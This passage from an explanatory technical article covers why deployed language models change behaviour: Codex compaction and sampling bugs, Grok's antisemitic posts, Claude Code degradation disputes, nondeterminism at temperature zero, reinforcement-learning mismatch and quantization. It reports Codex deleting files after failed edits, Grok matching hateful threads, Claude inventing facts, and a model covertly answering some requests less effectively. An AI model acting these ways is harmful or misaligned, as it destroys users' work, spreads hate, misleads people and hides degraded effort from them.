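A growing share of sessions used compaction, so average performance could decline even if OpenAI changed nothing. The company has since reduced how often Codex summarizes earlier summaries and added a warning encouraging users to keep conversations short. Users had also connected more external tools to Codex over time, and Codex performed better with simpler setups in OpenAI's evaluations.

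The engineers also found that when the model failed to apply a change to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again. If someone interrupted the agent between these two steps, the file was lost. OpenAI planned to limit this behavior immediately and to train later models to avoid it.

Much of the report covers possible causes that the team ruled out. Evaluations of the program's versions since 0.40, of two months of prompt changes, and of the web search option showed no decline. The team also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of API versions. It found two extra newline characters around the list of tools and concluded that they did no harm. These negative results are useful because complaints alone don't show which component to examine. But OpenAI published almost no scores, so readers can't check how small the effects were.

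### Constrained sampling

The Codex team also found a bug that could make a reply switch languages partway through. The bug was in OpenAI's implementation of *constrained sampling*, a technique that blocks tokens that would break a required format. Moonshot's Enforcer for Kimi K2 uses the same technique.

Before each token, a program works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to valid output. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

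p′_i = p_i / Σ_{j∈A} p_j  for tokens i in A

Constrained decoding ensures that a finished reply has the right form, but it can make the model produce text it would otherwise almost never write, because the formatting rules apply only to the next token.

Suppose the model can begin a reply with A or B, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the format permits both. Everything the model is likely to write after B fits the format, but a continuation after A has only a 1 percent chance of fitting. If the model wrote complete replies and a program threw away the invalid ones, about 92 percent of the remaining replies would begin with B (0.1 out of 0.109). Constrained sampling still begins with A nine times out of ten, and then forces the model into one of the valid continuations, which together had a probability of only 1 percent.

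The forced tokens become part of the context. If they form a sequence that is rare in the training data, the model has learned little about what should follow, so its next predictions become less reliable. This can happen even when the text looks ordinary to a person, because the same word can be encoded as one token or several, and the model may have seen one version far more often than the other.

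OpenAI's bug led to token sequences that were *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the text the model had learned from. The report doesn't explain the coding mistake. In the example the team published, the model describes in English where a program uses a certain function, then finishes in Korean. The Korean sentence still gives sensible advice about the code. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

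The symptom resembled the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's replies two months earlier. An outsider could not have told from the replies alone that the causes were different.

### The Grok posts of July 2025

Poor code and stray Korean are mostly a nuisance, but in July 2025 a change in the software around a model led to a safety failure. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X through the account @grok. On July 8, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

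xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated a piece of code that prepared the input for @grok. The update accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. After running ablations, xAI blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

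According to xAI, the three lines made Grok favor an engaging reply over its usual values and reinforce whatever views were already in the thread. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler, but matching the tone of a thread full of hate speech means writing more of it.

xAI also stated that the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model", as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes it. It is plausible that the weights had not changed. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update.

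xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts, but Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about political correctness does not appear in their history. This fits xAI's claim that the instructions were added through a separate route, but it also means that nobody outside the company could confirm they had been active. Anyone who tested Grok with the published prompt would have tested a different configuration.

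At about the same time, xAI also changed Grok's public prompt. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) reported that xAI had updated the prompt over the July 4 weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought Grok's training had probably contributed as well.

That is likely, because a prompt can only bring out behavior that the weights make possible. A model with stronger training against hate speech might have received the same three lines and still refused. xAI's ablations can show that the posts depended on these lines, but they can't rule out that the weights also played a part. Testing this would require giving other models the same instructions and threads and comparing the replies.

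### Do companies degrade models on purpose?

Users have long suspected that companies secretly weaken their models to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in the second half of 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied any significant change. The suspicion returned in spring 2026 because Anthropic was visibly short of computing power, with outages and tighter limits at peak hours. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted demand had stretched its infrastructure.

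The most detailed evidence from users came in early April, in a complaint on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The complaint called Claude Code unfit for complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD. The underlying analysis also appears under another developer's account, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The press credited Laurenzo, but benvanik describes the data as his own. The data cover 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, from January 30 to April 1.

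The analysis divides the early part of this period into three stages. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Approximate number of edits | 1,200 | 14,400 | 14,900 |

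Editing a file without reading it is likely to break something, so this measure is meaningful. The logs also contain a signature for each block of reasoning, and the signature's length has a 0.97 correlation with the length of the reasoning. In the analysis, the median block length estimated from these signatures fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February.

The data have serious weaknesses as a test of Anthropic's conduct. They come from one developer, who ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in March. The baseline has less than a tenth as many edits as either later stage. The logs may also have gaps, since they contain 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model, and every prompt should need at least one request. Claude wrote the analysis, using the logs of a user already convinced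 that Claude had become worse.

Cherny replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the display in March, without reducing the reasoning itself. Claude might therefore have misread the logs. This could explain the later data, but not the drop in February, when all the reasoning was still visible. For that period, Cherny pointed to *adaptive thinking*, a feature Anthropic introduced on February 9 that lets the model vary how long it thinks. He also mentioned the lower default effort of early March.

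His answer supports part of the complaint, because the steepest fall in measured reasoning came after a change Anthropic made deliberately, though the company expected adaptive thinking to work better than a fixed budget. InfoQ wrote that the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes in Anthropic's April report. The dates fit less well, because the decline in the logs began in mid-February, before the earliest of the three changes on March 4.

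Adaptive thinking is not among those three causes, even though Cherny had found signs of trouble with it. After a user sent him five sessions run at high effort, he reported, writing again as bcherny, that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off until the company had investigated. The person who wrote the analysis replied that he had already done this and set effort to the maximum, and that it had not helped.

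The author's figures give little support to his further claim that Anthropic rations reasoning according to server load. After March 8, the median length of the signatures varied by a factor of 8.8 between hours of the day, compared with 2.6 before. But the highest value comes from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning and the next highest from an hour with 50. Without these two, the factor is again about 2.6. Reasoning was also shorter in the evening and at night than during working hours, the reverse of what users had reported.

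Other evidence is weaker. Nolan cites the head of a security company who said that his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and task completion rates. She does not explain how these measures combine into a single figure. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation as a further explanation, in which people get used to a model that once amazed them and begin to notice its mistakes. Habituation cannot account for bugs that Anthropic has confirmed, but it does make complaints a poor guide to when a decline began or how large it was.

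Anthropic denied to Axios that the lower default had anything to do with a shortage of computing power. It gave delay and token use as its reasons. These are hard to separate from cost, because a model that thinks less answers sooner, uses less of the customer's allowance and occupies fewer of Anthropic's chips. Under a flat subscription, using fewer chips saves the company money. No public document shows that saving money was the motive, but outsiders can't rule it out.

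In the April report, Anthropic writes "We never intentionally degrade our models", and a few lines later describes its decision to lower the default effort. The two are compatible if "models" means the weights or the API service for developers, because neither changed. They are also compatible if "intentionally degrade" means making quality worse as a goal, because Anthropic's goal was faster replies and it accepted a small loss of quality to get them.

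A Claude Code user would probably understand the sentence differently. Anthropic chose medium effort knowing from its own tests that it gave slightly worse results. In ordinary language that is a deliberate reduction in quality, even if it was a reasonable one that the company announced and let most users reverse. The denial fits the other two changes better, because nobody intended to delete reasoning on every turn, and the length limit had passed weeks of tests.

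Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic did weaken a model on purpose. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction on requests about frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would still answer these requests, but less effectively and with no notice to the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, its safety report on the model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

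*Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes the system card as listing several possible methods, including modified prompts, steering vectors (which push the network's internal state in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning of a small number of parameters. Fine-tuning would change the model's weights as well as the software around it.

Anthropic said the restriction was meant to avoid helping other developers speed up frontier AI. The case therefore does not support the theory that companies weaken models to save computing power, though it does contradict the word "never". After a day of protest from researchers, including some who usually side with the company on safety, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the restriction visible to users.

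## Why identical requests get different answers at temperature zero

A developer who sends the same prompt to the same model twice at temperature zero can get two different answers, even when the software works as designed and nobody has changed the settings. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but the replies can still differ because a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions.

### Rounding and the order of additions

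Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a token's logit is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the small terms one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so the total stays at 10.0. If it adds the small terms to each other first, it gets 0.16. Adding this to 10.0 gives the exact sum, 10.16, which rounds to 10.2.

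If a rival token has a logit of 10.1, greedy decoding picks the rival with the first order of additions and the original token with the second. The weights, prompt and decoding rule are the same in both cases.

The number formats that models use are more precise than this, but a model also adds far more numbers. A single entry in a matrix product is often the sum of several thousand products. Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero: 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. Rounding errors in BF16 are much larger, but they usually change the chosen token only if the top two tokens are nearly tied.

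### Thread timing or batch size?

Rounding can make replies vary only if the server changes the order in which it adds the numbers. Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes.

A GPU divides a long sum among many cores that work at the same time. One explanation for the differing answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip combines their partial sums as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues described the process this way in June 2025, writing that the scheduling of threads, the streams of work a GPU runs in parallel, determines the order of the terms. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines quoted a sentence from their paper and argued that thread timing is not the cause when a model answers requests.

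As his first piece of evidence, he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU in BF16, and every result matched the first one bit for bit. If the timing of the cores determined the order of additions, some results should have differed.

Some GPU operations depend on timing. In an *atomic add*, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, so the order can change from run to run. But a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds, because there are equally fast alternatives. When there are many rows of numbers to sum, each core can take whole rows, and when there are few, the software can split a row into parts and combine the partial sums in a fixed order. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree that forward passes do not use atomic operations for their sums in *LLM-42*, a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington.

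The forward pass is therefore deterministic in the sense that the same batch of requests always gives the same results. But a user controls only one request in the batch. The number of other requests depends on how busy the server is, and kernels divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. Each calculation gave the same result when repeated, but the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The difference was this large because the inputs ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, which made the intermediate sums and their rounding errors large.

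Later work supports this account. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the standard kernels but forced every batch in the generation phase to have the same size. On each of three large models, 32 prompts produced the same tokens with exactly the same probabilities whether each prompt ran alone or all 32 ran in one batch. If thread timing were changing the order, fixing the batch size should not have been enough to make the results match. However, the test generated at most eight tokens per prompt, so it could have missed a rare effect.

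The dispute does not undermine the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. All of these can change the order of additions even if thread timing has no effect.

### Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention

Three operations in a forward pass add up long lists of numbers. To make the whole pass batch-invariant, engineers have to keep the order of additions in all three the same for every batch size.

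*Normalization* rescales the vector of numbers that represents a token. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each entry x_i by the root mean square of all d entries and multiplies it by a learned weight w_i:

y_i = w_i · x_i / √((1/d) Σ_j x_j²)

The sum in the denominator depends on the order of additions. In a large batch, each core handles whole vectors. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split one vector among several cores. For a vector of four values, one core would compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while two cores would compute (a + b) + (c + d). The simplest fix is to never split a vector, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

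A *matrix multiplication* kernel divides the output into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. A 1,024-by-1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, but the H100 GPUs that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores each. To use the remaining cores, the kernel may also split the sums inside each tile, a technique called *split-K*. For small batches, it may switch to a chip instruction that can add numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch.

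This makes the operation slower. The batch-invariant kernel from Thinking Machines ran about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found that the peak speed of one matrix multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 63 percent, from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second.

Attention is harder because it also adds up contributions from earlier tokens in the same request. The order of addition can therefore depend on how the server divides that request, as well as on the other requests in the batch. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. The server can avoid this difference by writing the new keys and values into the cache before computing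 attention, so that the layout is always the same.

Long contexts create another problem when there are only a few requests, because the kernel has to split the attention sums among cores or the calculation takes too long. Standard kernels set the number of parts according to how many cores they need to fill, for example by dividing 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

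### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines tested the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with the physicist's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct. The 8 replies can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72 versions.

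With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Producing 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with vLLM's standard kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel reduced the batch-invariant time to 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than with the standard kernels.

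### How much test scores vary

Different wording may not change whether an answer is correct. To measure how often it does, Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Two of the models had been trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers ran each model with greedy decoding in all 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32).

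The results varied most on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | Long reasoning | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
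| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

A developer who tested the first model once in BF16 could easily report a score 9 points higher or lower than a colleague who used the same weights and prompts on different hardware. This is the study's most extreme case. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The study's configurations also differ more than those of a service that uses only one type of GPU.

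FP32 made the scores much more stable, but it did not always make the text identical. The first model's replies still differed between configurations on 24 percent of the hardest programming problems, compared with 100 percent in BF16.

These figures measure how much the scores spread, not whether rounding makes the model worse on average. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean with error bars. They recommend FP32 for researchers who can do only one greedy run.

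### Why long reasoning amplifies small differences

Rounding is more likely to change at least one token in a longer reply. Suppose it changes one token in 10,000 on average. A 200-token reply has a 2 percent chance of at least one change, and a 20,000-token chain of reasoning has an 86 percent chance.

Near ties also seem to be common in reasoning models. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" and "have" probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 percent as the next word under one configuration. Under another, the probabilities were 46.64 and 46.65 percent, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know".

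One changed token also tends to change the rest of the reply. Gond and colleagues sent requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two replies to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they almost immediately differed again. Comparing tokens by position may exaggerate the change in meaning, because inserting one word shifts all the later tokens. In a mathematical argument, though, one different word can lead the model to try another method, which may give a different answer or take much longer. When the first model in the table ran in BF16, the length of its replies to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

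Rounding can also matter at higher temperatures, because it changes the probabilities the decoder samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured token probabilities in batches of different sizes, using four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four models. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1.

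The softmax formula explains much of this pattern. At a temperature of 1, a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about

p(1 − p)δ

This is 0.25δ for a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.01δ for a probability of 0.99. A model that is nearly certain of each token is therefore less sensitive to rounding. Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this relationship to estimate the effect from the probabilities in a single run, without repeating the run many times.

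### Larger models

Yuan and colleagues did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters. The Feynman test shows that replies from a much larger model also vary, but it used one prompt and did not measure accuracy.

In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used a temperature above zero but fixed the random seeds, so the replies should still have been identical. For every AIME problem, Qwen3-32B gave a different reply in each of nine configurations. Changing only the number of GPUs could shift the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-8B by more than 4 points.

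Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. Zhang and colleagues warn that rounding can be more disruptive in these models, because a tiny change in the router's scores may send a token to different subnetworks.

For commercial services, Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atil and colleagues that found gaps of up to 70 percent between the best and worst scores available from repeated runs. The typical difference between two runs is probably much smaller, since this figure compares the extremes. An outside tester can't be sure that rounding caused such a gap, because the provider may have changed something else between runs.

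### Ways to make replies repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels have spread quickly. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and SGLang, another open-source serving engine, has a deterministic mode. DeepSeek built such kernels into the training software for its DeepSeek-V4 model. Some other remedies avoid rewriting all the kernels, and some handle changes that batch invariance does not.

*LayerCast*, from Yuan and colleagues, makes the rounding errors smaller but still lets the order of additions vary. It stores the weights in BF16 to save memory, converts them to FP32 one layer's matrix at a time just before each multiplication, and does all calculations in FP32. A rounding error is then much less likely to reverse a near tie, but it still can.

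*LLM-42* (Gond et al.) generates tokens with the normal fast kernels and then checks them. After a fixed number of tokens, the same model processes them again in a batch of fixed shape, so the second calculation always adds numbers in the same order. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the check, discards the tokens after it and continues from there. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the check, because rounding differences in the cache could otherwise affect later tokens.

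The check is relatively efficient because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. An operator can also limit it to requests that need repeatable replies, such as safety audits. However, the user has to wait for the check before seeing each group of tokens.

*CoRun* prevents mismatches by processing each prompt alone and then padding every generation batch to a fixed size with dummy tokens. For a given batch size, most standard kernels treat every position the same way, so a request gets the same result regardless of its position or the other requests in the batch. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed size of 256 in their experiments. Padding works well when most places in the batch hold real requests, but it wastes a lot of computation when only a few do.

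None of these four methods guarantees the same reply if the operator changes the number of GPUs. When several GPUs share a layer, each can compute part of a sum before they combine the parts. Dividing the work among four GPUs instead of two therefore changes the order of additions. The *tree-based kernels* from Zhang and colleagues solve this by arranging all the additions in a fixed tree. For eight terms, the order is always

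((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

The grouping stays the same whether one GPU computes the whole tree, two each compute half, or four each compute one pair. Across 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different replies per AIME problem with standard kernels, about 8 with batch-invariant kernels, and one with batch-invariant and tree-based kernels together.

| Method | Measured cost | Main limits |
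|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | SGLang: 24–36% lower throughput on Llama-3.1-8B (Gond and colleagues). vLLM: up to 74% lower on large models (Zhao and colleagues) | Results can change with the number or type of GPUs |
| FP32 and LayerCast | Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16; LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | No guarantee; with LayerCast, up to 3.4% of replies still differed |
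| LLM-42 | At most 11% of tokens recomputed (Gond and colleagues) | Tested on one model with 8 billion parameters |
| CoRun | Usually slower than standard vLLM, but 15–324% higher throughput than its batch-invariant mode (Zhao and colleagues) | Inefficient with few simultaneous requests |
| Tree-based kernels with batch-invariant kernels | 22–63% longer response times on Qwen3-8B (Zhang and colleagues) | Tested on models of up to 32 billion parameters; no quantized formats yet |

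These slowdowns were measured on different models, chips and software versions, so they can't be ranked reliably. The estimates for vLLM and SGLang also come from researchers who were presenting faster alternatives and may have chosen workloads that favored their own methods.

The slowdown also depends on how many users need repeatable replies. Gond and colleagues ran 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. With LLM-42, the speed was 911 tokens per second. A commercial service would therefore lose a lot of speed by offering SGLang's deterministic mode to a few customers, unless it kept their requests on separate servers.

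### Do the deterministic modes work?

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 in September 2026. They checked whether the logits stayed bit-for-bit identical when they changed the batch, split the prompt into different chunks, or reused cached work. They also compared logits from the generation phase with those for the same tokens in the prompt phase.

On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison with both attention kernels tested. SGLang's deterministic mode passed every comparison with one kernel, but with the other, its prompt and generation phases matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons.

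On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, both engines had mismatches in all four categories. With one attention kernel, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching results in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, up from 70 in its default mode, but in none of the 90 comparisons between ways of dividing the prompt. One cause was how the kernel handled Gemma's layers that look only at nearby tokens. It checked the longest request in the batch to determine whether more distant tokens needed to be hidden. The result also affected how the kernel divided the work, so a long request from one user could change the rounding for another.

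These results probably overstate how often ordinary users would notice a difference. Qin and colleagues used random tokens as prompts and chose lengths close to the points where the software changes its method. Different logits also often produce the same token. Still, the tests show that an operator cannot assume a deterministic mode works for every model.

Vosti, the researchers' own engine, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they supplied a formal proof that its replies are deterministic under stated assumptions. It currently runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. It generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

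A deterministic engine can still be wrong. As Qin and colleagues point out, an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic. Determinism would mainly make faults easier to find. Anthropic's engineers might have traced the approximate top-k bug sooner if they could have reproduced a bad reply regardless of the server's load.

### Why the mismatch disturbs reinforcement learning

Rounding can affect a model's weights as well as its replies if the model is trained with *reinforcement learning*. In this form of training, the model generates replies, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

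Developers usually use two programs for this. A serving engine such as vLLM generates the replies because it is fast, and a separate training program calculates how to change the weights. Both have the same weights θ, but they add numbers in different orders and so compute slightly different probabilities. In a simple version of the method, the update is

θ ← θ + μ · E_{a ∼ π_serve} [R(a) · ∇_θ log π_train(a, θ)]

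Here, a is a generated token and R(a) is its reward. The gradient ∇_θ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make token a more likely, and μ controls the size of the step. E is the average over tokens drawn from π_serve, the serving engine's probabilities. Training is *on-policy* if π_serve equals π_train, the training program's probabilities, and the formula then gives the right average direction. If the two differ, some tokens appear in the training data more or less often than π_train implies, and the training becomes slightly *off-policy*.

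A standard correction, *importance weighting*, multiplies each update by π_train(a)/π_serve(a). If the serving engine gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.45, the update gets a weight of 0.9. The ratios multiply across a reply. If each were off by 0.1 percent in the same direction, the product for a 4,000-token reply would be off by a factor of about 55. Random errors would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total error of about 6 percent.

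Thinking Machines compared three ways of training a model with about 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Without any correction for differences between the sampling and training programs, the reward collapsed partway through training, at about the same time as the two programs' probabilities moved sharply apart. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also without it when the company made the two programs match bit for bit. An exact match is therefore one solution, but this experiment does not show that it works better than importance weighting.

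Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems, using four GPUs for serving and dividing the work differently for training. The model solved 60 percent of the problems with standard kernels, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels, and 73 percent with the tree-based kernels, which removed the mismatch completely. The model was very small and the problems were easy, so the gain may differ for larger models.

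### The objection from "Stochastic CHAOS"

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that trying to make replies identical is a mistake, because a language model defines a probability distribution over many possible replies and a single fixed reply hides the rest. The paper claims that deterministic evaluation underestimates both what a model can do and how easily it fails, and that it prevents the use of methods that generate several chains of reasoning and compare their answers.

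Safety tests that use greedy decoding can miss rare harmful replies. Suppose a model usually refuses a dangerous request but complies once in 1,000 sampled replies on average. Greedy decoding may never produce the harmful reply, however often the tester repeats the request. With sampling, 100 replies give about a 10 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and 3,000 give about a 95 percent chance.

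This is a strong argument against testing a model with one greedy reply per prompt. It is much weaker against batch-invariant kernels, because they remove numerical noise but still allow deliberate sampling. SGLang's deterministic mode can sample at any temperature and uses a seed to fix the random choices. A tester can generate 3,000 different replies from 3,000 seeds and later reproduce any of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise early in their paper, but their main criticisms concern the loss of sampling.

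Numerical noise is also a poor way to explore what a model might do. In the Feynman test, "Queens" and "New" must have had almost equal probabilities, because rounding changed which ranked first. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would have chosen each about equally often, but the server produced "Queens" 992 times and "New" 8 times. Those counts depended on the batch sizes that happened to occur, so they did not reflect the model's probabilities.

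Joshi and colleagues propose two alternatives to identical output. *Distributional reproducibility* means that each kind of reply appears with the same frequency across seeds, batches and hardware. *Semantic stability* means that replies keep the same meaning and safety even if the wording changes. For most users, these properties matter more than identical text. But they are harder to verify, because estimating a frequency requires many replies and comparing meanings requires judgment, while a program can easily check whether two texts are identical.

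The objection is also right that deterministic engines can mislead testers. If a tester runs each prompt once at temperature zero, a deterministic engine will give the same score every time the test is repeated, which can make the result look more certain than it is. With an ordinary engine, a second run might have produced a different answer, and the tester would have seen that the first was a close call.

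## Reduced precision, compressed caches and differences between providers

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order in which a server adds numbers, but the result also depends on how precisely the server stores them. Operators often lower this precision because a 4-bit copy of a model needs only about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original, so it fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster. The rounded weights are the same for every request, so the rounding can shift the model's behavior in a consistent direction.

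### How quantization rounds a number

In its simplest form, quantization divides a number w by a scale s and rounds the result to an integer q. The chip multiplies by the scale again when it needs the number:

q = round(w / s)

w′ = s · q

A 4-bit integer can take sixteen values, for example −8 to 7. Suppose two weights, 0.70 and 0.12, share a scale of 0.1. Dividing 0.70 by the scale gives 7, which converts back to exactly 0.70. Dividing 0.12 by the scale gives 1.2, which rounds to 1 and converts back to 0.10. If the larger weight were 7.0, the scale would have to be 1.0 to fit it into the range, and the smaller weight would round to 0. One unusually large number, an *outlier*, can therefore cause the small numbers that share its scale to round to 0.

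To limit this damage, engineers divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale, and the scales take up some memory. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) uses the default format of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Each group of 64 weights shares a scale and an offset, so the format needs 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it needs 5 bits.

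### Weights, activations and the cache

Operators quantize a model's weights once, before it serves any requests. They can also quantize *activations*, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each request. Engineers write the two bit widths together, so W8A16 means 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The key-value cache can have its own format.

Weight quantization replaces most of a model's stored weights with nearby values, while quantizing activations or the cache doesn't change them. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model therefore doesn't have the weights that the developer trained and tested. People still usually call it by the original's name because nobody has trained it further.

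But some low-bit models are originals rather than compressed copies. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists the official formats of three open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro have 4-bit weights in their expert layers, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 runs in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. For gpt-oss-120b, the 4-bit version is the original. The number of bits therefore matters less than whether the operator runs the weights as the developer released them. Even an operator who does so can depart from the reference setup by compressing the cache, which that setup stores in BF16 for gpt-oss-120b.

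### Flips

Developers usually check a quantized model by comparing its benchmark accuracy with that of the original, but this comparison can miss many changed answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) quantized models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in six ways and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers were *flips*, meaning they changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only the method with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused a negligible number of flips.

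The gains and losses nearly cancel out, even though a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse a small gap. One 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones.

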